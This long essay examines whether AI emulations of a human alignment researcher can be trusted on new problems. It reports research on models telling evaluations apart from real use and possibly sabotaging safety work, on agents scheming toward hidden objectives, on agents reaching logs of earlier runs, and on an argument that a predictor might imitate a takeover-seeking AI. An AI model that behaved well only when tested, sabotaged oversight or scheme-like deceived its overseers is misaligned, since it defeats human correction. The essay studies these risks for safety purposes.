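The system might also behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found that models can tell such evaluations from real use when prompted to.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent for a system that behaves differently when tested. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution until the test was over. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. But the engineers had written the cheating rule in advance, and the software couldn't generate a new one when the researchers changed the test. The researchers could also let the cars pollute for a few hundred miles without risking a catastrophe.

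An unprecedented alignment problem may allow no second attempt. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had to be confident that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained that it couldn't, because the burning region would always lose energy faster than it gained it. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but in 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, partly because they had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

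These cases show that people can sometimes reason correctly about a danger they can't safely test. But the people involved had well-understood physics to work from, and alignment has no equivalent theory. Other industries use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that safety cases, which engineers designed for mature technologies, are less valuable when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model.

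The decisive evidence may exist only once stronger systems do. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was longer and much more flexible than most earlier suspension bridges. It opened in July 1940 and twisted apart in the wind that November. Its designers had little warning from experience with stiffer bridges. Engineers then studied the problem by testing models in wind tunnels, because aerodynamics has rules for scaling a small model's behaviour up to full size. AI researchers also study small models, but they have no comparable rules for predicting which new behaviours will appear in a much more capable one.

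So each feature has a partial precedent, but the solution in each case depended on another feature being absent. Researchers caught Volkswagen's cheating by testing its cars in real use, which isn't safe when there is no second attempt. Engineers learned from the bridge because they could build another one. Regnault could rely on agreement between thermometers because thermometers don't respond to being compared. None of these solutions would work for an alignment problem with all four features, and no past problem seems to have had all four.

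The precedents are still useful for testing an emulation on one feature at a time. If an emulation of Regnault, built from his work up to 1840, predicted his comparison method, that would be better evidence about work without labels than predicting several more of Brandvik's probe papers. This test has the same problem as the Einstein test, since strong modern models have already been trained on accounts of Regnault's work.

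### Popper and the missing answer key

Some philosophers have argued that forecasting new knowledge is impossible in principle. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper gave this argument:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

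Popper defended the second step by arguing that no predictor can work out its own future results before it reaches them. He applied this to scientists, calculating machines, and whole societies of predictors. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, this person has to say what a wheel is, and by doing so has already invented it.

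Popper's argument doesn't rule out an emulation that discovers in 2027 what Brandvik would have discovered in 2040. He limited his claim to a predictor's own results, and one predictor may be faster than another. The lab wants the discovery whether the emulation "predicted" it or just made it first.

The argument does show that the team can't have an answer key for an unprecedented problem. Someone outside the team could hold Brandvik's 2025 papers because she had already written them. If someone already held her solution to the problem of superhuman honesty, the lab wouldn't need an emulation. The team can only judge the emulation on other problems and argue that the result carries over, and Popper's logic doesn't settle whether it does.

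### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, bases a related worry on history instead of logic. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out all its rivals, which works only if the true theory was among those they considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argues that it often wasn't. Scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence just as well and that later scientists accepted.

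One of Stanford's main examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. The parent's body therefore produces the material that forms the child's. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material, although this would have explained much of what he knew.

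The team's case for trusting an emulation has the same weakness, because in its calculation after five hits the team assigned no probability to a kind of emulation nobody had thought of. Brandvik's own research would share this weakness if she concluded that a system was honest after ruling out every form of deception she could imagine.

Critics reply that today's scientific communities are much larger and search more thoroughly than Darwin and his contemporaries could, so past failures may be a poor guide. Stanford has answered that professional careers, peer review and large projects can make modern science more conservative. If the lab ran a thousand emulations of Brandvik, they would search faster than she does, but faithful copies would overlook many of the same possibilities. Emulations of a thousand different researchers would probably overlook fewer.

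Stanford's argument also doesn't establish how often people will miss the alternative that matters. Defenders of emulations can point out that someone eventually thought of each alternative he describes, or it wouldn't be in the historical record.

### Sampling novelty from history

Defenders can argue that every past breakthrough was new in kind relative to the work before its cutoff. Heredity, relativity and computation each required concepts that earlier work didn't contain. No single case closely resembles an alignment problem, but a varied set might be a representative sample of new kinds of problem. If emulations of many different scientists predicted their work through many different breaks with the past, it would be odd to insist that emulations must fail at the next one.

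This is a good argument, and much better than relying on one famous case. Its weakness is that a list of breakthroughs contains only problems that somebody solved and that others recognised as solved.

Suppose 100 past problems were new in kind when people first met them, and people solved 40. The team builds emulations of the scientists involved in those 40, and 28 of the emulations do what the original scientists did, a success rate of 70%. If the team has no results for the other 60 problems, the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% (if all the remaining emulations would fail) to 88% (if all would succeed). A larger sample of solved problems would not narrow this range much, because the uncertainty comes from the lack of results for the unsolved ones.

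The missing problems probably also differ from the solved ones in whether a proposed solution can be checked, which is the difference that matters most. People usually recognise a solution because they have found some way to check it, so a list of recognised solutions leaves out many of the problems where people never agreed on what would count as success.

But a fidelity test can include some of the missing cases, because it requires only a record of what the original did, and scientists leave records of their failures. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unite gravity and electromagnetism, and never found one that worked. The team could test whether an emulation with a cutoff in the early 1920s would make the same attempts and abandon them for the same reasons. Adding cases like this would make the sample much more representative.

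The sample would still leave out problems that nobody noticed and people whose notes nobody kept. It also can't include a problem that gave people only one chance and killed everyone who could have recorded their failure. And a success rate from past cases applies to the next problem only if that problem resembles a random draw from the same collection. Most famous breakthroughs were about planets, atoms or inheritance, which can't detect a test and change their behavior in response. An emulation could pass tests based on all of these breakthroughs, and the team testing it would still have learned little about how it handles a subject that behaves differently when tested.

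### Wentworth on why imitation can offer only limited help

Wentworth, who found imitation worth trying in an emergency, also gave a general reason to expect little from it. For the sake of argument, johnswentworth assumed that the model had no harmful aims of its own. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A useful answer must go beyond existing writing, so the model has to generalise far from its training data.
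2. If it generalises well enough, it may also work out that AI will probably take over before the date in the prompt.
3. The most accurate prediction of a "johnswentworth post from the year 2050" would then be text by a future AI pretending to be him, perhaps written to help bring about its own takeover.
4. So the model has to generalise far enough to be useful but not far enough to be dangerous. Nobody knows how wide that range is, or whether it is wide enough.

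Wentworth thinks a prompt can't reliably solve this problem by asking for research from a world in which no AI takes over. A prompt makes the model predict what usually follows such text in our world, but he wants it to predict what researchers would write if the world were different. That would require altering the model's internal representation of the world, and the tools for doing so were still crude when he wrote.

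He measures the difficulty in bits. If the model assigns humanity a 1 in 32 chance of surviving advanced AI, people need log₂(32) = 5 bits of help. If the chance is one in a million, they need about 20. In the second case, even a successful request for a world without a takeover may go wrong, because the most likely worlds of that kind may be very strange. Suppose that out of ten million possible futures, nine avoid a takeover because of a nuclear war or an asteroid and one because researchers solve the problem. Asking only for a future without a takeover would then lead to the researchers' solution 10% of the time.

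Readers of the post raised three objections. One reader suggested simulating the same short period repeatedly. The researcher would wake up on the same date each time, with no memory of earlier rounds but with a written record of all the work so far. The model would never have to predict the distant future, and it could occasionally query the real researcher to check whether its predictions were still accurate. The reader acknowledged that some danger would remain if a takeover could happen within the simulated period. This proposal largely answers the third step, and it suits an emulation of Brandvik, who could work through a new problem a day at a time. But hundreds of such days would take the record far from anything she had written, and small errors could build up.

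Another commenter objected that Wentworth treats an unlikely world as one that is hard for the model to simulate. If rain and sun are equally likely each day, any particular 20-day sequence has a probability of about one in a million, or 20 bits, but such weather is ordinary and the model needs no special ability to describe it. The commenter suggested choosing weather that would change voter turnout and so elect politicians who favour strict AI regulation. The commenter admitted that the model might conclude that a powerful AI was controlling the weather. Still, the objection shows that the number of bits is a poor measure of how far a model must generalise.

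A third commenter pointed out that the model's predictions would affect the future it was predicting. In the commenter's example, if each model doubles the chance of success, the only self-consistent prediction is success. But a zero chance is also self-consistent, because doubling zero leaves zero. Wentworth replied that he had left such loops out deliberately because they complicate many schemes in different ways.

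For a copy of Brandvik, the objections weaken the part of the argument about future AI, because the lab can describe the problem and ask what she would do about it today instead of asking for a paper from 2050. But the argument's first step applies however the lab phrases the request. Wentworth advises starting with dates in the near future because they are safer, and a holdout test also provides the most evidence for those dates. The evidence gets weaker as the emulation's answers become more likely to contain something new.

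### Carrying trust from checkable to uncheckable research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He wants an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and much faster. He thinks this is easier than building an aligned superintelligence directly.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate research. People can examine the output, for example by checking a paper for errors, or the process that produced it, for example by asking whether the author is honest and competent. Examining the process becomes more important as the output becomes harder to check. People often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work and not just to please a reviewer, but they have much less evidence of this kind for an AI system.

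He then sorts research by how people can check it:

- Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text.
- Ordinary empirical science requires more judgement, but experiments expose many mistakes.
- Conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much long-range forecasting, offers no such feedback. People think about the arguments and debate them, but never get to see the answer.

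Brandvik's probe papers are empirical, while the question of what honesty means for a superhuman system is largely conceptual. Carlsmith thinks people are fairly good at judging empirical work and much worse at judging conceptual work.

His plan is to automate the empirical work first, where people can catch mistakes. The lab would then use the automated researchers to improve its methods for evaluating everything else. They could run large numbers of experiments on how models generalise, look inside models for signs of deception, and test ways for AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The lab would trust AI on conceptual research only once these methods gave it good reason to.

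A model trained on the work of a top researcher called Bob could be a shortcut to the system Carlsmith wants, if it could be trusted to act like Bob even where nobody can check its output. Carlsmith says it is an open question whether this would work, either in principle or with the amount of Bob's writing that exists, but that people can investigate it by studying how such models behave.

Carlsmith's plan is a sounder way to use a holdout test than treating a pass as proof. A pass would justify giving Brandvik's emulation more empirical work, and the results would help show where the emulation can be trusted next. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next, but each stage can improve the methods for judging the one after it.

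One serious doubt is that trust earned on past cases might not fully extend to new kinds of alignment problem. A commenter on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people can ultimately judge progress in AI capabilities by hard measures such as revenue or electricity production, but they can evaluate alignment only by fallible human judgement. On this view, capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however much effort people put into alignment.

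The other doubt concerns the argument for the final step. A commenter on *Automation collapse* notes that nobody yet has a well-developed argument that people could recognise correct automated safety work. The commenter suspects that anyone who found one could often use it to design a simpler scheme, in which humans specify more of the structure and the AI does less. If so, knowing enough to trust Brandvik's emulation on conceptual questions might make the emulation less necessary.

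Carlsmith admits that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk. The lack of a second attempt matters most for that judgement.

### Safety assessments that have to be right the first time

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute. They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps to show that the next one is safe. At each stage, the lab combines its research into an overall estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the lab deploys the agent.

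They argue that this could end in disaster even if no research agent tries to sabotage the work. Much alignment research has no clear standard of success, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the aether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. Experiments and Einstein's theory eventually corrected that mistake. A lab that wrongly concludes an AI system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error, so it can't rely on the same process of correction.

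Combining the evidence is hard even when every paper is accurate. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next agent isn't scheming but share a hidden assumption. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the lab starts with even odds, and each paper is twice as likely to find what it did if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption, that the lab still gives this assumption a 10% chance of being false after reading them, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The probability of scheming is then:

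0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

The risk is about 5%, which is 50 times what the lab would estimate if it overlooked the shared assumption. The lab could easily make this mistake with a thousand copies of Brandvik, because all of them might split their data at random. Each copy adds less independent evidence when the copies are more faithful.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI's errors to be harder to spot than human ones, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming.

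A faithful emulation would have an advantage here if the team trained it to match Brandvik and not to win approval. That training would reward it less for hiding errors, and its errors should look like hers, which colleagues know how to find. But this advantage depends on the emulation staying faithful on the tasks that people can't check. Even then, faithfulness would lower the AI's error rate only to Brandvik's, which may be too high for a decision that the lab can't reverse.

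Bowkis and colleagues propose holdout tests as part of their solution. Research completed after a model's training cutoff contains many hard judgements whose outcomes are now known, so they suggest using it to study whether skill on easier tasks carries over to harder ones. They also suggest giving agents the notes and code from a real project and measuring how well the agents continue it. These tests would show how an agent handles difficult judgements of a kind that people eventually settled, but Bowkis and colleagues say that nothing can directly measure an agent's performance on a task that nobody can evaluate.

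One reply is that most assessments won't be irreversible. A lab can release systems gradually, each only slightly more capable than the last, so that many mistakes show up while they are still harmless. This is a good reason to proceed in small steps, because it would reduce the number of one-shot decisions. But at some stage a system may be able to do serious harm before anyone can correct it, and success with weaker systems is only indirect evidence about that stage.

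### When matching the original isn't enough

Even if a past case could show that the emulation was perfectly faithful to Brandvik, the lab still wouldn't know how much that would help on a problem Brandvik couldn't solve. A perfect emulation of Einstein in 1925 would have spent decades failing to unite gravity and electromagnetism. Running a thousand copies at a thousand times his speed might only have produced the same failure sooner. The copies would become useful if the extra time let them get past the point where he was stuck, but then nobody could check their work against his.

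An emulation that fails where the original researcher would fail can still be useful if the researcher knows when to stop. Suppose that Brandvik, given a problem about a superhuman system, would work on it for a month and then tell the lab that her methods don't apply. An emulation that did the same would give the lab an important warning. An emulation that had learned from her papers that she always reports an accuracy figure might produce one anyway. Published papers are a poor guide to whether a researcher knows when to stop, because researchers rarely publish the projects they gave up on.

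On some problems, there may be nothing definite to match. Brandvik's response to an unfamiliar problem might depend on which colleague she spoke to first or which paper she happened to read that week. Suppose that if she could face the problem many times from the same starting point, she would look for a new source of labels 40% of the time, compare several detectors 35% of the time and turn to game theory 25% of the time. The probability that two of these Brandviks would choose the same approach is:

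0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345

If Brandvik could meet the same new problem for the first time twice, she would make the same choice only about a third of the time. An emulation that made each choice with the same probabilities as she does would be perfectly faithful, yet it would match her actual choice only about a third of the time. The team couldn't distinguish it from a mediocre emulation with one trial, and they get only one because Brandvik can meet a new problem for the first time only once.

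The difficulty grows if solving the problem would change how she thinks. After a year of work, she might adopt new concepts, reject her earlier standards and disagree with the views she held at the cutoff. Different conversations during that year could lead her to different views, each of them her own. The lab could ask for the answer she would give today, the one she would give after a year, or the one she would endorse after hearing every objection. These answers could differ, and her thirty papers don't determine which one a faithful emulation should give.

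## Further tests, and how far to rely on an emulation that passes

The team can't be sure from Brandvik's papers what she would do with an unfamiliar problem. But while she is alive, the team can give her and the emulation a problem no one has written about and compare their answers.

### The same problem, answered twice

Suppose the problem is a model that answers honestly in English but may lie in a language nobody at the lab reads. Brandvik has a day to write down what she would try first, what result would change her mind and when she would give up. The emulation gets the same materials and answers separately. Two weeks later, Brandvik answers again without looking at her first attempt. Judges read her first answer, then read her second answer and the emulation's in random order and try to pick which of those two is hers.

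The second answer shows how much Brandvik's own answers vary. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used the same idea with 1,052 American adults. They interviewed each person for about two hours, asked them the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and had language models imitate them. On a long-running survey of social attitudes, participants repeated their earlier answer 79.5% of the time. Simulations that combined the interview with a person's other survey answers matched that person's answer 72.8% of the time. Choosing the most common answer to every question would have matched 59.3% of the time, so the simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency.

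The simulations did worse on games played for real money. Their average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with only basic facts such as age and race. The participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Knowing much more about people's opinions didn't help predict their choices. Brandvik's blog may also predict what she says about research better than what she does when an experiment will take her a month. The team should therefore give some of the problems real consequences for her, for example by having her carry out the plan she chooses.

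Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, offers a way to score the judges' guesses:

indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × accuracy − 1|

If the judges are right half the time, they are guessing, and the emulation scores 1. If they are right 70% of the time, it scores 0.6. If they are always wrong, it scores 0, because they can evidently tell the two apart. The score applies only to those judges and that procedure. Brandvik's former students, for example, might notice things that strangers would miss.

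Brunet also argues that over a long period a good copy should diverge from the original "as the original would have diverged from itself". This standard helps when Brandvik might reasonably choose any of several approaches, because the team can check over many problems whether the emulation agrees with her about as often as she agrees with herself.

If the judges pick correctly on 11 of 20 problems, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 32 to 77%. They could be guessing, or they could be able to spot the emulation three times out of four. The team would need more problems to narrow that range, and it can invent them, which it can't do with surprising papers.

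The team has to ask the judges which answer is Brandvik's, not which is better. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) reports that philosophers who didn't know who had written each answer rated an AI system above human experts for accuracy (4.5 to 4.1), clarity (4.6 to 4.2) and even originality. If asked to pick the better answer, judges might prefer an emulation because it no longer makes Brandvik's mistakes. Even when asked to identify Brandvik's answer, they might reject a faithful one because it is too polished, so someone outside the team could reduce every answer to a plain list of decisions before the judges see it.

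The experiment with Daniel Dennett shows why the second answer matters. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own on two of the ten questions. Perhaps the model had come closer to his usual view than he did that day, or perhaps the experts were wrong. A second set of answers from Dennett would have helped to tell which, but nobody can collect one now because he died in 2024. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Dennett thought most of the model's answers were "pretty good" but a few were nonsense or obvious failures.

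Even with a living researcher, the second answer isn't fully independent of the first. Brandvik may repeat what she remembers writing, which would make her look more consistent than she is and set too strict a standard for the emulation. If she has kept thinking about the problem, her answers may differ more than they would have on two fresh attempts. A longer gap makes her less likely to remember her first answer but gives her more time to change her mind.

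The test also takes a lot of Brandvik's time. Answering twenty problems twice would take her 40 working days, and the researchers a lab most wants to copy are the ones with the least time to spare. The team can also only set problems it knows how to describe. It can ask how to detect lies without labels, but not about a difficulty that people will only recognise after years of work with stronger systems. Even on the question it can ask, a day's answer shows how Brandvik would start but not what she would arrive at after a year of research.

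### Worlds with different laws

Testers can also make sure that no text contains the answer by inventing the world the problem is about. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, describes such a test in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Its AI system, Albert, explores five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules that don't hold on Earth. Albert has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours. One agent proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses which to pursue, and a third runs the experiment. They repeat this until the agent in charge decides to submit a theory.

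The results varied a lot between worlds. Albert found all five chemistry rules with GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, it found every rule with Gemini and missed one with GPT-5.5. In ecology, physics and genetics, it found no more than three of the five rules with either model, and there were some rules that no model found.

These scores are generous, because ARIA counted only each model's best run out of three in each world and didn't penalise wrong rules. A model that found one, two and four rules in its three runs would score four. Agents sometimes tried to read the logs of earlier attempts when they could reach them, so ARIA had to isolate the runs. Scores rose steeply over the six months before the report, so a model's failure in one of these worlds may be weak evidence about its successors.

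In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) looked at where the reasoning breaks down. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read ten or twelve observations in everyday language and had to work out the rules behind them, restate those rules precisely, predict new cases and then review their own work. Each stage ran in a new session, with only the written answers carried over. Each model made five attempts in each world.

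| World | Main rule | Attempts that passed | Failed attempts in which the model's review found no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered mechanics | Force produces speed, not acceleration (F = mv) | 6 of 15 | 5 of 6 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | Things move according to what they are made of | 6 of 15 | 7 of 9 |
| Decay | Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

The last column covers only attempts with a mistake in the physics. Three of GPT-5.5's attempts in the first world failed instead because it had found the right rules but organised them badly. A single wrong prediction was also enough to fail an attempt, so the pass rates understate what the models could do.

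In the decay world, the models sometimes fell back on familiar physics. Of their 60 numerical predictions, none had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size. The most common mistake was to apply the decay to energy. A spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so if energy fell by 1% a second, the swing would fall by only about 0.5%. After 100 seconds, a 10 cm swing would be about 6 cm, but in this world it is 3.7 cm. An emulation might make a similar mistake with a new alignment problem, describing it correctly but working out the consequences as if it were an old one.

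The reviews showed that the models failed to notice their own errors in at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained them. These rates are rough because each model made only five attempts in each world, but they give a lab no reason to rely on an unsupervised emulation to report when a problem is beyond its ability.

Both studies measured capability, since neither had a particular researcher to match. They would become tests of fidelity if Brandvik explored the same worlds. The team could record which instrument she used first, when she abandoned a hypothesis and when she decided she had enough evidence, then compare her choices with the emulation's. It should also have a few other lie-detection researchers explore the worlds, because any competent person might make many of the same choices.

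Constructed worlds can also include some of the features that history rarely combines. The team could build one in which the thing under study behaves differently during a test, no score shows whether a theory is right, and the researcher can act only once. But somebody has to design the deception, so it can't be of a kind that nobody has imagined. Brandvik also knows that nothing terrible will happen if she gets it wrong.

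### How fidelity falls with distance

The team can sort its targets by how far they are from Brandvik's record and measure the emulation's fidelity at each distance. A single average over all these tests would hide where the emulation stops being faithful.

One possible measure of distance is the number of bits of guidance a model needs to reach a hidden paper's idea, which Wen and colleagues counted. The team could give a model Brandvik's record and treat papers that need more bits as further away. It would have to use the same model throughout, because the count depends on the model. On the same papers, GLM 5.3 needed a median of 102.4 bits, about one and a half times as many as Claude Fable 5.1, while a combination of three models needed 55.8.

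*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that distance matters. In its benchmark, models try to reconstruct how each of 217 AI researchers approached a paper on a new topic. A small language model scored each reconstruction from 1 to 5 for similarity in meaning to the real paper.

| What the model read first | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
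|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the author | 3.22 | 3.41 |
| Another author's papers | 2.94 | 3.19 |
| The author's papers on earlier topics | 3.13 | 3.33 |
| The author's other papers on the new topic | 3.44 | 3.59 |

The author's papers on earlier topics were more useful than a stranger's papers, but both models did slightly better with no history. Only the author's papers on the same topic improved on having no history, and part of that improvement probably comes from the subject matter they reveal rather than a better picture of the person. Still, the result is discouraging for an emulation that has to carry Brandvik's way of thinking to a new subject.

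The models became somewhat better at avoiding approaches the author had criticised, even when they had read only the papers on earlier topics. With those papers, Qwen3's score for this rose from 3.62 to 3.83. A researcher's dislikes may be easier to apply to new topics than the researcher's ideas. But the scoring compared the models' answers with the author's record, so a model that had just read that record had an advantage.

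Suppose the team sorts Brandvik's targets into four steps, from routine sequels at step 1 to reversals of her own conclusions at step 4, and the emulation matches her on 80%, 65%, 50% and 35% of the targets at each successive step. The match rate falls 15 percentage points per step, so a straight line fits perfectly. An S-shaped curve in which the odds of a match are multiplied by about 0.54 at each step fits almost as well.

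| Step | Measured | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| 2 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | unknown | 20% | 22% |
| 6 | unknown | 5% | 14% |
| 7 | unknown | −10% | 8% |

The straight line has to be wrong by step 7, because a match rate can't be negative. The S-shaped curve may be wrong too. The match rate might level off at 30% because some of Brandvik's choices are obvious to anyone, or it might drop to almost nothing as soon as there are no labelled statements. The four measurements don't rule out any of these possibilities. With 20 targets at each step, the 35% comes from seven matches, and its 95% confidence interval is about 15 to 59%.

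A more basic difficulty is that the team doesn't know which step a problem that is new in kind belongs to. Wen and colleagues' measure requires someone who already knows the hidden idea, so it can't give the distance to an idea nobody has had. The problem may not even lie further along the same scale, since the scale reflects differences among papers that share most of their concepts. Extending the curve to such a problem is an extrapolation, like the emulation's own answer to it, because it assumes that whatever made the emulation less faithful between steps 1 and 4 will continue in the same way.

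The curve is more useful within the range the team has measured. It can show that the emulation needs more supervision at step 3 than at step 1, provided the team knows why fidelity fell. If the targets are invented problems that Brandvik answered twice, the team can check how often her two answers agreed. If they agreed on 85, 70, 54 and 38% of the problems at successive steps, the emulation matched her answers nearly as often as she did herself, and most of the fall would come from her own choices becoming less predictable. If they agreed on 85% at every step, the emulation would have become less faithful.

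### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

A lab doesn't have to decide in advance where the emulation stops being reliable if the emulation can ask Brandvik during the work. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that can ask the person it imitates, and proved several theorems about it, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021).

The imitator keeps many possible models of the person it copies and updates the weight on each whenever it observes the person act. Before each action, it uses only the models with the most weight. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person.

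Suppose two models of Brandvik have most of the weight, and she could run her probe, collect new labels or consult a colleague.

| | Run the probe | Collect labels | Consult a colleague | Chance of asking Brandvik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar problem, model A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Familiar problem, model B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | |
| Lowest | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Unfamiliar problem, model A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
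| Unfamiliar problem, model B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | |
| Lowest | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 85% |

On the unfamiliar problem, the two models each give a high probability to a different answer, so the imitator usually asks for help. This is much better than picking the model with the higher holdout score, since both may have predicted Brandvik's papers equally well.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks less and less often and that its choices come to resemble the person's. They also prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is limited too. Unlike earlier theory, these results don't require a world that restarts after a mistake, so they are relevant to alignment, where a lab may not get a second attempt.

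The limits are very loose, however. Let w be the weight that the true model of Brandvik has at the start, and let α be a setting that determines how many models the imitator takes seriously. A smaller α makes it more cautious. The true model stays among those it considers with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The limit on questions, for a number of possible actions A, is:

expected sum of (chance of asking)³ ≤ Aα⁻³(24/w + 12)

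With three actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the true model stays under consideration with a probability of at least 90%. But the limit on the sum is about 7 trillion, so the imitator could ask Brandvik at every step for trillions of steps without exceeding it. The limit on bad events is also very loose, because it is below 100% only for events that Brandvik herself would cause with a probability far smaller than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

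The imitator did far better than this in a small simulation where it recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. It had about half a million models to choose from. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left. A client needed a recommendation on only about 12,300 steps per run, so the imitator asked about 4% of those recommendations.

The simulation was also easier than imitating Brandvik because one of the half-million models was exactly right. The theorems also assume that one model is exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. A lab would probably use a few emulations built from the same language model. If they all predicted that Brandvik would keep using labelled statements, their agreement would not trigger a request for help, even if she would have changed her approach. The theorems also require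 a good choice of α, which depends on the unknown w. The stronger theorems assume that the world responds in the same way whoever chose the action, but colleagues might treat a proposal differently if they know it came from an emulation.

The other drawback is that the method takes up Brandvik's time. Suppose each decision takes her an hour and takes the emulation almost no time. If it asks her about 4% of decisions, 100 decisions take 4 hours instead of 100, and the work goes 25 times as fast. If it asks about 85%, they take 85 hours, so the lab saves very little. The method handles the unfamiliar problem more safely mainly because Brandvik makes most of the decisions. Adding copies makes the shortage of her time worse, because a thousand emulations would all be waiting for her. Asking questions in batches would interrupt her less often, though Cohen and colleagues note that one way of batching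 needs more questions in total.

### Restarting from the present

In the reader's reply to johnswentworth, a simulated researcher keeps waking on the same date. The simulated researcher could also check in with the real one on a schedule. In the more realistic version, the starting date moves forward with the real calendar. The simulated Brandvik would start each day with the real Brandvik's latest papers and notes plus the record of the project, and the real Brandvik would inspect the project at intervals.

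Regular checks are useful because a small daily chance of departure adds up. If each simulated day has a 2% chance of taking the project somewhere Brandvik wouldn't have gone, the chance of 100 days without a departure is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If she checks every five days, each five-day stretch has about a 10% chance of containing a departure, and she can send the project back to the last good point. This takes 20 checks per 100 simulated days. She should write down what she would do next before reading the emulation's choice, so that it can't sway her.

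In a scheduled check, Brandvik might also notice an error that all of the question-asking imitator's models share. The imitator can't discover such an error, because it asks questions only when its models disagree. The lab could use both methods, although they would compete for her time.

Brunet also describes a delegate, a related kind of partial copy that exists for one task and ends by leaving a short report. Brunet conjectures that a copy that knows someone can reset it may gradually stop behaving like the original, because its mistakes have no lasting consequences for it. For example, Brandvik might be cautious because a bad paper would damage her reputation, but a copy that lasts a day has no reputation to lose. The conjecture is untested, but the team could test it by telling some copies that their work will be permanent and others that it won't.

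### What each kind of evidence permits

How much evidence the lab needs depends on what it wants the emulation to do, and close resemblance doesn't always matter. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated people could replace some of the participants in a study. Across 12 behavioural studies, the simulations could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which individuals differed from the average. Shuffling the simulated answers among the participants, for example, would leave the average unchanged but remove any information about a particular person. A simulation that rates everyone 10 points too high can still be useful, because researchers can measure the error on a few real people and subtract it.

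Wang and colleagues conclude that resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for replacing human data. An emulation that overestimates the accuracy of every lie detector by 10 points could still help the lab choose between two of them. An emulation that sounds just like Brandvik and gets the average accuracy right would be useless for that choice if it couldn't tell which detectors work.

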